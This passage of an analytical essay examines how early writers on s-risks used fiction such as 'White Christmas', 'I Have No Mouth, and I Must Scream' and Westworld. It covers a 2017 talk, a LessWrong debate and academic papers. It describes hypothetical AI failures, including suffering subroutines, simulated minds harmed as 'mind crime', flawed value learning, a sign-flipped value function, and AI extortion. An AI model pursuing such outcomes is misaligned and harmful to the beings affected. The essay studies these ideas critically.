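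Daniel's historical examples were better evidence. He pointed out that factory farming and most wars cause immense suffering, although the people responsible rarely want the suffering for its own sake. These examples support the claim that harm doesn't require evil intent, and they don't depend on Matt's story. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, Daniel also gave a talk called "Moral threats: the most plausible route to dystopia?" at the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2017, two months before Boston. He was evidently thinking about threats as a source of terrible futures before he wrote about Matt.

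Daniel ended this part of the written version with an aside that the *Black Mirror* story "wasn't an s-risk". He thought it illustrated the importance of artificial sentience and showed an agent causing severe suffering without evil intent.

In Boston, he said that Matt wanted to make the copy comply, but he did not argue that Matt wasn't evil or say whether the episode was an s-risk. He used wars to explain the conflict route and did not return to the episode.

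| | As he gave it in Boston | Written version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the story comes true | "quite unlikely" | "virtually certain it won't happen" |
| How Greta's case reaches cosmic scale | Confinement for life, for a large population of uploads across the universe | Confinement multiplied by many orders of magnitude |
| Main example of conflict | Most wars | Matt and Greta |
| Whether the episode is an s-risk | No mention | It is not |
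| Pascal's wager | No mention | Daniel denies that he is making that argument |
| Toy example of a safety measure | An uncontrolled AI that at least creates no extra conscious simulations | An AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years |

Anyone who cites the talk for the view that Matt was not evil is therefore citing the written text. In the room, the speaker used Greta's example to open the talk and to help the audience imagine the scale, but argued against the evil-intent objection without it.

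### The Terminator, and the questions in Boston

Daniel thought reducing s-risks was difficult but not hopeless. He said some work on AI safety already helped, and international cooperation might too. Disaster shelters would not, since they make survival more likely without changing what the survivors' future is like.

Another worry was that talk of cosmic suffering would sound too strange to attract money or support. Daniel answered by pointing to AI safety. He wrote that ten years earlier nearly everyone had ridiculed or dismissed the risks of superintelligent AI, or misrepresented them "as being about The Terminator". By 2017, Bill Gates was recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses brain emulations, paperclip maximisers and "mindcrime", Bostrom's word for harm to conscious beings simulated inside an AI. Daniel concluded that solid arguments can win support for a strange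 cause.

Daniel's talk includes both a film that had made a risk harder to understand and a television episode meant to help. He did not discuss why the two differed. One possible explanation is that people had used *The Terminator* to summarize what researchers feared, whereas Daniel used the episode for a limited purpose and told the audience that its story would not come true. But listeners do not always remember such qualifications along with the story.

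The questions afterwards give a faint idea of what people took from it. The moderator began with one that several people had sent in, asking Daniel to help them visualise an s-risk that did not involve AI or uploaded brains. Daniel replied that the most plausible scenarios do involve artificial sentience, because software minds would be easy to copy in large numbers and run efficiently. He added that a messier future, in which many groups control AI for their own purposes, might produce something more like factory farming, where people misuse a new technology because they do not care enough about the results.

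The question might mean that Greta's story had led the audience to think the subject was only uploads. It might equally be a reaction to the argument, which was mostly about artificial sentience. Other people asked why anyone should care about a mind in a computer, and why a superintelligence would bother to make its simulated minds suffer. Daniel answered the first question with a thought experiment about replacing a brain with chips, one neuron at a time. There is no obvious point at which it becomes right to stop caring about the person. He answered the second by saying that AI systems often learn from signals about how well or badly they are doing, and that later, more sentient systems might still learn that way. Nobody brought up the episode during the question period in the transcript.

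### The discussion on LessWrong

Kaj Sotala posted a link to the written version on LessWrong in June 2017. The post drew 106 comments, which is a lot, although Althaus, Gloor, Tomasik, Sotala and Daniel wrote some of them, and a handful of other people wrote many of the rest.

The most enthusiastic reader called it the most important thing they had read on the site in a long time. This puzzled Althaus, because the 2016 essay, posted on LessWrong the previous October, seemed to him to have similar content. He asked whether the reader had missed that essay or it had "(catastrophically)" failed to explain the idea. The reader answered that they had seen similar articles before, "but somehow this was the first one that shook me".

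The same reader gave a fuller explanation elsewhere in the thread. They still believed that s-risks were much less likely than x-risks, but no longer thought this made it fine to ignore them. They now pictured the possible superintelligences as a landscape. Most of it is a flat plain, where AIs kill everyone. In the middle is a tall, thin peak, the AI that gets human values right, and around the peak is a pit of near misses, far deeper than the peak is high. If aiming at the peak was more likely to end in the pit, they would rather have the plain.

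This reader thought the pit was so deep because pain is easier to produce than the many things that people value. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the site, pointed out that the linked article did not contain that argument, and the reader said it had come to mind the day before. Carl Shulman, from whom Tomasik had taken the idea of suffering subroutines, doubted the argument. He agreed that pain is easier to produce with present technology, but expected that full control over a nervous system, or a digital version of one, would allow pleasures intense enough to balance the worst pains. The person most affected by the talk was therefore defending an argument that Daniel had not made and that did not involve Greta.

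Another reader tried to explain why the talk had succeeded where earlier articles had not. They thought "s-risks" was a catchy name, especially for people who already knew "x-risks", and noted that this time it was in the title. Terms such as "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, had made some of the older discussions hard for them to follow. They also said that someone could read the summary, introduction and conclusion of the 2016 essay without learning that Gloor and Althaus considered s-risks much worse than x-risks. Gloor replied that they had made the essay "balanced" on purpose, since he endorsed the stronger conclusion only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness. But he agreed that more people should be concerned about s-risks and found it worrying that the essay had not conveyed this well.

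At least one reader disliked the opening, complaining that they had to scroll a long way to find out what an s-risk was and had lost interest by then, "mainly because generalizing from fiction is not useful". Tomasik replied that there was a definition of sorts in the first sentence below the title slide. Someone else recommended the 2016 essay instead, which has almost no fiction in it. Daniel thanked the reader and added a paragraph with a definition at the top of the page, but kept the Greta example in place. The added paragraph now has the "cosmically significant" wording, so someone must have changed it after 2019. The body of the text keeps the older definition.

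One sentence about factory farming provoked a longer argument than the story did. A commenter quoted the statement that s-risks are "roughly as severe as factory farming" and added only "/facepalm". Tomasik explained that "severe" referred to how bad things are for each individual, regardless of how many are affected. The commenter objected that some people regard factory farming as an efficient way to produce food. Gloor thought that most people, including many who reject veganism, find it terrible.

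### Unsong and Surface Detail

Readers also brought up other fiction. The enthusiastic reader mentioned *Unsong*, in which a fictional Peter Singer declares that destroying Hell is the most important task for effective altruists, and praised Scott Alexander for seeing the issue before everyone else. Another commenter objected that Alexander had drawn on ideas already familiar on LessWrong, and alluded to the "infamous scandal", evidently Roko's basilisk. Sotala, however, recalled that people on the site had expected a failed AI to kill everyone, and that nobody had treated the scandal as a sign that s-risks deserved separate work. Banks's *Surface Detail* came up in an exchange about how old the concept was.

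A story clearly influenced one commenter's reasoning. The commenter recalled that in *Unsong*, the demon Thamiel is more or less the reverse of a friendly AI, since he wants the opposite of what humans want. Such a being would need to know an enormous amount about human values. The commenter inferred that s-risks must be hard to bring about, because an AI would have to get about 90 per cent of the way to sharing human values and then turn sharply away from them.

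The reply separated two things that the demon combines. Maximising human suffering requires a detailed model of human values, but causing an astronomical amount of it only requires filling a great deal of space with people living in bad conditions and keeping them from leaving. The reply gave an example: "Instead of Thamiel, imagine immortal Pol Pot with space travel." The commenter thanked the other for the clarification and had by then noticed that Daniel dealt with the point about three quarters of the way down the page.

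Here fiction did mislead a commenter, for a few hours at most. But the story was *Unsong*, which Daniel had not used. It made s-risks seem *less* likely, because the commenter took a demon's deliberate torments as the standard case.

### Christiano's estimate

The most substantial criticism came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The enthusiastic reader had suggested that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an x-risk without being a million times less probable. Christiano distrusted the figure of a million. He thought the right comparison was the expected badness of an s-risk divided by the expected badness of an x-risk, and that averaging the ratio itself was a mistake.

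The average ratio of badness can be very different from the ratio of expected badness. Suppose someone has equal confidence in two moral views. On the first, extinction has a badness of 1 and an s-risk has a badness of 2 million. On the second, both have a badness of 2 million. The ratio of s-risk to extinction is 2 million on the first view and 1 on the second, so the average ratio is about a million. But the expected badness is 2 million for the s-risk and about 1 million for extinction, which makes the s-risk only about twice as bad.

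Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than x-risks, and that the available ways of directly reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those figures, direct work on an s-risk is the better choice only if the s-risk is more than 1,000 times as bad as an x-risk. He accepted that someone who really held the million-to-one view should mostly be concerned with s-risks. His figures support this, since a million is 1,000 times the threshold.

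A factor of 100 is far from Daniel's "not much more unlikely". Some of the gap may be because they were counting different things. Daniel counted any severe suffering on a cosmic scale, including accidents. Christiano was interested in "optimized suffering", presumably suffering that something produces as efficiently as it can, and he thought that even people who care only about suffering should ignore everything else. Of the scenarios discussed, only conflict and an unknown category, written as "???", made sense to him as sources of it. Gloor agreed that most of the suffering in the pit around the peak would be accidental and comparatively unoptimised, but he still thought it extremely bad by present standards. Whether accidents matter thus depends on how much worse optimised suffering would be, which neither Christiano nor Gloor estimated.

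One commenter thought conflict was the most plausible route, but expected the first superintelligence to take control quickly, which would leave no rivals to fight. Sotala was not convinced. He wrote that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and still have not ended up with a single power in charge.

Christiano also had a different kind of conflict in mind from Matt's. He thought almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering, which gives others an incentive to threaten them with it. The tortured minds are then hostages, used to extort something from a third party who cares about them. Matt tortures the person whose behaviour he wants to change, and would have no use for a compassionate onlooker. Someone who learned about conflict from the episode could easily miss the mechanism Christiano found most credible.

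### Why the story's effect is hard to isolate

Compared with the 2016 essay, the talk had a new title that included the short name, a stronger claim, a simpler explanation for newcomers, and the example of Greta. The reader who was shaken in 2017 but not in 2016 could have been responding to any of these changes, or to having met the idea several times. Dai asked this reader whether they had not already realised it themselves in 2012.

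The comments contain some evidence against a large effect. The people who explained what had impressed them mentioned the argument, the title and the name, and the clearest comment on the opening was a complaint. But people are often poor judges of what moved them. A vivid scene can make an abstract argument feel weightier without the reader noticing, and the reader will then credit the argument. There is also no record of the people who closed the page at the first picture of Greta without commenting.

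Everyone in the discussion had access to the same text, which opened with the story, and the audience in Boston had heard it too. To measure the story's effect, FRI would have needed to show a random half of the readers a version that began with the definition, then ask both halves how likely they thought s-risks were and what they imagined one would look like.

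## AM, Westworld and digital hells in the 2017 paper and other introductions

The early introduction to s-risks that mentions the most fiction is *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), an academic paper by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor of FRI. The journal *Informatica* received the manuscript on 31 August 2017, about two months after the Boston talk. The paper argues that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as human extinction. It mentions seven stories, or eight counting the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, and puts five of them in footnotes. Five of the roughly 75 entries in its bibliography are works of fiction.

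Sotala and Gloor mentioned Harlan Ellison's AM in a footnote, to illustrate what cruel people might do with better technology. They did not mention it where they discussed the suffering an AI might cause.

### Prevented or caused

Sotala and Gloor sorted bad futures by whether a superintelligence would be their "cause or cure", in the words of the paper's title. Some would come about unless somebody stopped them, which a superintelligence could do if it became a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Others would come about because somebody had built a superintelligence badly.

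Sotala and Gloor also distinguished three kinds of bad outcome. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a fraction of the population may be in torment at a given time, but the population is so large that the total suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, more people at a given time have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a *pan-generational* net suffering outcome, the same is true when counting everyone who will ever live. To compare the last two with extinction, they used a very simple calculus in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and never existing as 0.

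Read literally, AM's Earth is a net suffering outcome. Its five inhabitants are all miserable, so it scores −5, while an empty planet would score 0. It also fits the worst corner of Sotala and Gloor's version of Bostrom's grid, the "global hellscape", in which everyone lives in hellish conditions. But their general definition of an s-risk kept the 2016 threshold of astronomical scale, and AM's Earth falls far short of that. Sotala and Gloor did not apply their categories to any of the stories, so they did not have to address this mismatch.

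### Omelas as a moral view

Sotala and Gloor surveyed the moral views that give people a reason to care about s-risks. One is the intuition that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering as bad as torture. They found it in the common belief that minor pains never add up to something worse than an instant of torture, and in versions of utilitarianism that treat suffering beyond some threshold as impossible to outweigh. They also found it in "philosophical fictional works" such as Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas".

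In the 2016 essay, which Gloor co-wrote, Omelas stood for a type of future, a very happy one with some serious suffering in it, whereas in the paper it stands for a judgement about such futures. This use makes no prediction, so it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to build Omelas. The story is an imperfect example of the intuition because most of Le Guin's citizens accept the bargain. Only the few who leave seem to share the view that Sotala and Gloor had in mind. The two also said that they were not surveying opposing intuitions.

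### Overwork without a villain

Sotala and Gloor thought a future could become terrible through competition alone. Their main example, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was a world where most minds are uploads that work constantly and competition favours the most productive. Nobody knows whether those minds would be happy. If anxious or unhappy minds turned out to be more productive, they would take over the economy.

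Bostrom described what such a life might feel like, and Sotala and Gloor quoted the description in full. In it, the reader imagines running on a steep treadmill while a timer counts down to the next break, which is more than 49 years away and will also be the runner's death. The description ends with the words "You wish you had not been born".

This is the most vivid depiction of torment in the paper. It appears in the main text and is longer than anything Sotala and Gloor wrote about a published story. Like the stories, it is invented, but Bostrom wrote it to fit an argument about productivity, so it has no plot or villain.

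Bostrom did not think this future was inevitable. The economist Robin Hanson, in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, expected uploads to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor replied that Hanson's forecast depends on economic pressure and well-being happening to coincide. That is a fair point, but the treadmill also depends on a coincidence, since unhappy minds would have to be the better workers. The passage makes the treadmill much easier to imagine than Hanson's future, but no more likely.

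They then generalised from work to other kinds of competition, citing Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about arms races and similar traps rather than his novel *Unsong*. In such traps, people have to give up something they value or lose to rivals who will. For instance, nearly everyone might be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to go first.

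Sotala and Gloor used the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that some things succeed only if many factors all go right. Only the name comes from Tolstoy's novel, which opens with a line about happy families being alike. The examples they cited were the domestication of animals and the stability of the microbes that live in them. They combined the principle with psychological research in which bad events affect people more strongly, and for longer, than good ones. They concluded that undirected development could eventually produce massive suffering, though they did not think it had to.

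Sotala and Gloor also gave the counterexample that people in the slums of Calcutta report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son, who was about to start a job at a bakery. But they added that being satisfied with life is different from being free of negative feelings, and left the question open.

### Cruelty-enabling technologies

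Most of the torment fiction in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure* is in a passage on "cruelty-enabling technologies". The passage fits on one of the printed version's twelve pages.

The passage begins with real cases. Crowds in Rome watched gladiators who had not chosen to fight, some of them convicted criminals, and many people still want criminals to suffer. One of the killers at Columbine High School wrote at length about wanting to rape and torture people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tortured members for dissent or "impure thoughts". Sotala and Gloor thought that active sadism was fairly rare today, but that a future civilisation might again accept cruelty as entertainment. They described three forms it could take with advanced technology.

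In one form, a society keeps criminals and "other undesirables" alive indefinitely and tortures them forever. Footnote 8 gives three fictional examples: Ellison's story, "Yes, Jolonah, There Is A Hell" by D. Ryding, and "White Christmas". Ryding's story belongs to Orion's Arm, a science-fiction setting that volunteers write together online. In another, sadists keep slaves and can heal their injuries in order to hurt them again. The main text mentions *Westworld* as a popular illustration of this, and footnote 9 adds Mary Gentle's "Human Waste", from a 2004 collection. The last form, for which Sotala and Gloor gave no story, is an online game full of conscious characters who exist for the players to kill.

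Sotala and Gloor used all these stories to illustrate possibilities and did not claim that any of them makes its scenario more likely. They described the plot of only one, the *Black Mirror* episode. For the stories by Ellison, Ryding and Gentle, they warned of disturbing imagery instead, which suggests that they were not trying to frighten their readers.

Gladiators and cults are evidence that some people want to hurt others, or to watch. They don't show what happens when victims cannot die, because until now victims always could, so the stories supply imagined cases. Neither the history nor the fiction in the passage shows how often people with such technology would use it this way. A few pages earlier, Sotala and Gloor had written that "no one intrinsically wants things to go badly", which is hard to reconcile with a passage about people who enjoy inflicting pain.

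Sotala and Gloor also chose a different example from "White Christmas" than Daniel, whom they thanked for his comments on the paper. Daniel had used the household copy of Greta to argue that terrible suffering does not require evil intent. Their example was Joe Potter's punishment, where somebody does intend the suffering. They described Potter as a killer in solitary confinement for "thousands of years", which leaves out that the prisoner is a digital copy and greatly understates the length of the sentence.

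The game, the only one of the three forms without a story, is less frightening to read about than the others, but it is the easiest to scale up and could be much larger. Sotala and Gloor pointed out that players of ordinary computer games routinely kill thousands of opponents, so the conscious characters could outnumber the rest of the civilisation many times over. Suppose a billion people play, each kills a thousand characters a day, and each character has lived for one hour. The characters would live through about 42 billion years of experience annually, roughly five times the estimate for the land animals killed for meat in 2020. One planet of players would need about 240 million years to reach the rough historical total of 10¹⁹ years, but a billion such planets would need only about three months. The figures for the game are invented, and an hour in a game may not be an hour of agony.

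### What a superintelligence might cause

The part of the paper about harm from superintelligence itself covers three mechanisms: suffering subroutines, mind crime and flawed realisation. According to a note, this part reprints material from an earlier report by one of the paper's authors, *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016). FRI released that report in June 2016, three months before the essay by Althaus and Gloor. The report mentions no stories, and the reprinted part of the paper mentions only one.

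Suffering subroutines, which Tomasik had described years before, get the most detailed treatment. Pain presumably evolved because it guides behaviour. If it is also the simplest way to guide artificial workers, an AI might build them to feel pain so that they work efficiently. Evolution gave people some sympathy for each other, which limits this kind of treatment in human societies. An AI without equals would not need to cooperate with anyone, so it would have no comparable reason to care about its workers' suffering.

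Sotala and Gloor doubted that such workers would even have pleasures to make up for the pain. They drew on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions prompt looser behaviour, such as play, which builds up skills, friendships and other resources over time. An AI running something like a command economy would supply its workers with whatever they needed for their tasks, and might not want them to build up resources of their own. Fear could then still be useful to it, but joy would be of very little use.

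Sotala and Gloor acknowledged that this could happen only if Fredrickson's theory is right and applies to artificial minds. Much also depends on which programs can suffer. If very simple ones can, an indifferent AI could easily create enormous numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, far fewer programs might suffer.

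An AI designed to make everyone happy could still make the same choice. Bostrom had estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, so a year spent designing workers that don't suffer would lose about 3 × 10²¹. An AI that maximised happiness minus suffering, and took the estimate literally, might decide to start at once with workers that suffer. Nothing in Ellison's story or *Westworld* resembles this case, where the AI causes suffering because it is trying to do good sooner.

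FRI did use an invented conversation to explain subroutines. "A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines", which appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications, *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, discusses why the internal processes of a superintelligence might matter morally. Like the treadmill passage, it was written to fit an argument.

The victims of mind crime are conscious beings in an AI's simulations. An AI might simulate people to study their psychology, putting them in various situations and deleting them afterwards, or it might rerun evolution, as in Tomasik's simulation scenario. The AI's motive in these cases is curiosity, or at most planning.

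Two of the pathways to mind crime involve deliberate harm. One is the kind of extortion that Christiano had described on LessWrong. The other is "libertarianism regarding computations". In this scenario, the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor thought this would "practically guarantee" that some of the human owners would be cruel on a vast scale, and they referred readers back to the passage with the stories. If one in a million of the people alive today used the gift for torture, there would be about 8,000 such planets or galaxies.

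A flawed realisation is a future that gets human values mostly right but has a flaw that drastically changes the result. An AI might learn its values from the wrong people or the wrong period. Sotala and Gloor's example was Victorian London, where opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth considered the "lascivious" dreams it might give women worse than the pain. An AI that gave such values too much weight could rank the prevention of suffering below them. It might also pick up the human tendency to celebrate cruelty. Sotala and Gloor warned that an AI following a slightly altered recipe for utopia could cause much more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with people. The most enthusiastic reader on LessWrong had reached a similar view that summer and pictured it as a pit around a peak.

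The only story in this part of the paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), illustrates flawed realisation. An AI whose maker got it almost right moves men and women to different planets and gives them new partners, designed to make them happier than their old ones did. The hero is devastated at losing his wife. Sotala and Gloor cited the story in footnote 11 and added that its world "does not seem to contain enormous amounts of suffering". Many of its first readers thought that world would be an improvement. The story shows how a small mistake can spoil a utopia, but not how bad the result could be.

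### Where AM belongs

Sotala and Gloor did not explain why they put AM with human cruelty. The placement is odd, because AM's prisoners are not criminals and no human society is left to punish them. AM is already a singleton and it causes suffering, so by the paper's own division it belongs with the harm that a superintelligence might do. Instead, they used AM, the best-known evil computer in this literature, as an example of something a good superintelligence could prevent. The most likely explanation is that the footnote is attached to a phrase about keeping people alive in order to torture them, which Ellison's story depicts, even though the torturer is a computer.

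Gloor's report suggests another reason AM would have looked out of place among the three mechanisms. Gloor divided bad outcomes into those caused by AI that does what its makers want, by near misses, and by AI that nobody controls. He thought an uncontrolled AI was unlikely to have goals that directly concerned sentient beings unless its design was "neuromorphic", meaning modelled on the brain. The suffering would come from what the AI built or computed while pursuing its goals.

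This led Gloor to compare a paperclip maximiser with a "paperclip protector", which cares only about the safety of a single paperclip. The maximiser can turn any matter into paperclips, so each simulation it runs leaves it with fewer. The protector has no better use for a galaxy than extra precautions, so it can run far more simulations. Gloor concluded that the protector might cause more suffering than the maximiser, although it sounds harmless, and noted that it might also be easier to bargain with. AM does not fit this comparison, because its prisoners' pain is one of its goals and its hatred of its makers is very human.

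The pathways in the 2017 paper leave out a deliberate route that Gloor's report called "retributivism", in which the AI is built by people who want to punish outsiders, as religious fundamentalists might want to punish sinners. In the paper, the wish to punish appears only under human cruelty. Retributivism is close to the digital hells in Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail*, but neither text mentions the novel. Ryding's story is the nearest thing to a digital hell in the paper's bibliography.

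One writer, Yudkowsky, did use Ellison's story for an AI that goes wrong, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a note on AI design last edited on 5 December 2017. He was concerned with outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If an AI is built to maximise V, a complete and correct description of human values, an error as small as one flipped sign would make it maximise −V. An extortionist could also learn from V exactly what to threaten.

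Yudkowsky called the result an "I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream" scenario. It requires an AI that specifically seeks or identifies the worst outcomes, whereas most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone. He considered it a much smaller target than extinction, or at least hoped so. Because the target is small, designers can try to stay well away from it. He argued that an early AI should not contain a full description of human values, and that people who label examples for it could use the same label for death and for everything worse. If somebody then accidentally flipped the sign, the AI would have no information about which fates are worse than death.

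The computer in Ellison's story hates people because it resents its makers. An AI with a flipped sign would need no resentment, but a reader who knows only the label could easily conclude that Yudkowsky expected AI to hate people.

Sotala and Gloor cited this note and recommended its approach, but they did not mention that it uses the title of Ellison's story as a label for a failure of AI design. Their paper cites the story elsewhere without connecting the two. This may be because they added the citation to the note late. They gave 11 December 2017 as the date they consulted it, more than three months after the journal received their manuscript.

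### Introductions without stories

Gloor's report comes close to fiction once. His version of the planet-for-everyone scenario includes rulers who are "curious and amused by seeing others hurt", and the same page links to a post on a film website and to r/simstorture, a Reddit forum named after the torture of characters in *The Sims*. Players of the game often torture their characters. Vice's *Why 'The Sims' Must Die* describes a player who put a character's bed in the middle of a huge maze, so that the character set out for work every morning and reached the exit only when it was time to go back to bed. Because the players are real people, their habit is better evidence of cruelty than a story is, but it is still weak evidence, since they have every reason to think the characters feel nothing.

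Tobias Baumann's introductions mention no stories. In a general introduction to s-risks, Baumann (2017) took factory farming as the model and argued, like Daniel, that it causes enormous suffering without any malice. He expected artificial minds to be so alien that people would struggle to empathise with them. He also thought s-risks were neglected partly because abstract arguments about the far future "don't pull on our emotional heartstrings", but he did not use a frightening story, which would be an obvious remedy.

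In his FAQ, Baumann answered a direct request for an example by describing an AI that simulates people to learn about psychology or to predict what they would do in a conflict. He then briefly added two other scenarios, a malevolent totalitarian dictator and the spread of wild animals to other planets. He cited no fiction, though it would have been easiest to use here. Baumann has revised these texts since 2017, so he may have removed a fictional example, but there is no sign that he did.

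*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) mentions fiction as a possible cause of suffering. People have long enjoyed violent entertainment, from gladiator fights and public executions to today's films and video games. Baumann noted that films and games have no victims as long as they are fictional, but would if their characters were conscious.

Baumann classed this risk as incidental, since the audience wants entertainment and the suffering is a by-product. Sotala and Gloor had put nearly the same scenario under cruelty. Both choices are defensible, because people watch violence for different reasons. A player who wants an exciting battle and would be just as happy with unconscious opponents fits Baumann's incidental category. A Westworld guest who comes to hurt someone fits his agential category, though the company that sells the tickets fits the incidental one.

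Baumann kept his examples short because people tend to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more typical than it is. He preferred outlining many scenarios to dwelling on one, and thought that all his examples together might cover only a small part of the total risk. Daniel had cited the same bias in Boston, but only after opening with a detailed story, which Baumann's advice would have ruled out.

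The last of these introductions is a podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, released on 14 June 2018. In it, Sotala went through the 2017 paper with the host, Lucas Perry. Neither of them mentioned any of the stories, although the conversation was for a general audience and the second season of *Westworld* was on television that month.

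In the podcast, Sotala relied on history instead. He mentioned the Holocaust, the slave trade and factory farming, and worried that such things might keep happening as humanity spread into space. To explain the view that nothing can make up for torture, he used a remark about Auschwitz by the philosopher David Pearce, without the reference to Omelas that had accompanied it in the paper.

Perry suggested that a superintelligence was unlikely to cause astronomical suffering out of malevolence, and Sotala agreed. He thought the amount of suffering would depend mainly on whether the incentives of whoever held power happened to favour it. But he also said that if an AI gave everyone vast computing resources to use as they liked, many malicious people would create beings to torture for fun.

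The closest thing to torment fiction in the conversation was Perry's thought experiment about a stranger in the street who threatens to simulate 10⁴⁰ minds in agony until the end of the universe unless paid a million dollars. Perry offered it as an example of a risk so improbable that nobody needs to act on it. He later asked whether one superintelligence might extort another without any contact, because each could predict the other. Sotala said he was too confused about such ideas to comment.

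| Text | Story | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor, on moral views | "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" | Moral view: nothing makes up for torture |
| The same, on competition | Opening line of *Anna Karenina* | Name for a principle |
| The same, on human cruelty | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream"; "Yes, Jolonah, There Is A Hell"; "White Christmas" (Potter) | Possibility: endless torture |
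| The same, on human cruelty | *Westworld*; "Human Waste" | Possibility: victims healed and hurt again |
| The same, on flawed realisation | "Failed Utopia #4-2" | Mechanism: an AI with almost the right values |
| Yudkowsky, on AI design | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Label for an AI that seeks the worst outcomes |
| Gloor, 2016 report | None | |
| Baumann, introduction and FAQ | None | |
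| Baumann, typology | None | Violent entertainment as a possible cause |
| Future of Life Institute, podcast | None | |

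## Whether a story can support a claim about risk

A story about a tortured digital mind can be used to explain a term, show that something is conceivable, move an audience or suggest that something is likely, and each use needs a different justification. The early writers on s-risks mostly used stories to explain and to illustrate possibilities, and none of them openly used a story as evidence of how likely something was. But an audience may infer more from an example than the speaker intended.

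### Four uses of a story

An example can explain a term even if it is wildly improbable. It only needs the features that the term refers to, and the speaker has to point out which ones they are. Greta's confinement in *Black Mirror* has the severity of an s-risk but not the scale, so Daniel asked his audience to imagine it on a much larger scale.

A coherent story can also refute the claim that something is inconceivable. Daniel used Matt to counter the idea that extreme suffering requires evil intent, and the counterexample would work even if nobody could build the device that holds Greta. But the episode can't show whether software feels anything, because Charlie Brooker simply wrote a copy that suffers. Showing that a real copy would suffer takes an argument about minds, which Daniel tried to give separately.

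A well-told story is just as moving when the claim behind it is false, but using one to move people is defensible if they already have good reason to believe the claim and it has not yet affected how they feel. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor thought many people were in this position. They wrote that people flinch from horrific possibilities, overestimate the chance of good outcomes and judge the scenarios they like to be more probable. They also warned that regularly thinking about vast suffering is demotivating and may lead to depression, so a frightening story could make some readers turn away sooner.

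It is hardest to justify using a story to suggest that something is likely. A story is evidence for an event only if writers are more likely to write it when the event is coming than when it is not. Suppose a reader puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1 per cent and thinks writers would be 10 per cent more likely to produce such a story if the catastrophe were coming. By Bayes' rule, learning that the story exists should raise the reader's estimate to about 1.1 per cent. If the writer had good reasons to expect the catastrophe, those reasons could raise the estimate further, but the plot would add nothing to them.

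### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been complaining about "fictional evidence" since a talk in 2003, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He set out the objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), after years of hearing people respond to the subject of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. His argument has roughly five premises:

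1. Storytellers choose events for their effect on an audience. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Bostrom, who observed that films do not show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes defeating an invasion, but it would be dull to watch.
2. A story has no room for uncertainty. The author must pick one course of events, down to the colour of a character's earrings. Yudkowsky parodied the alternative with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent.
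3. People then put all these details under a short label, such as "*The Matrix*", and treat them as a single assumption.
4. Most of the work in forecasting is finding the possibilities that deserve attention, and anyone who begins with a story skips it.
5. People do not believe the story, but they remember it as if it had happened somewhere, and they reason from it as they would from a historical case.

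He concluded that stories shift people's estimates, and narrow the range of futures they consider, without giving them any evidence.

He explained the fourth premise with bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. He called the world of *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, a 100-bit proposition, which makes it one possibility among about 10³⁰. Narrowing these down to four takes 98 bits, and choosing among the four takes only two more. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has therefore already assumed nearly everything that needed evidence. The figure of 100 is only an illustration.

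For the fifth premise, Yudkowsky noted that nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. Yet when he asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they objected that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had happened on another planet. He caught himself doing the same when someone cited a weak character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character did not exist. He allowed that Vinge's decision to write the character that way might deserve some weight if it reflected what Vinge really expected.

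The first premise fits torment fiction well. A computer that hates its prisoners makes a better villain than a billion miserable software components, because the components have no faces or dialogue. The third premise also fits, and ten years later Yudkowsky himself used the title of Ellison's story as a label for a failure of AI design. The fifth is harder to assess because Yudkowsky cited no experiment with films. He cited findings that a glimpse of a single word can affect people's estimates, and reasoned that a two-hour film could do far more damage.

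Yudkowsky objected even to using a film as a starting point for discussion, so his argument applies to Daniel's talk, although Daniel said that Greta's story would not come true. A reader on LessWrong made much the same complaint about the talk. A disclaimer addresses the danger that people will believe the plot, but it does less to stop the plot from influencing which futures they think of next.

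### What the experiments found

The best-known experiments on how detail affects judgements of probability are by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They tested whether people obey the conjunction rule, which says that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone:

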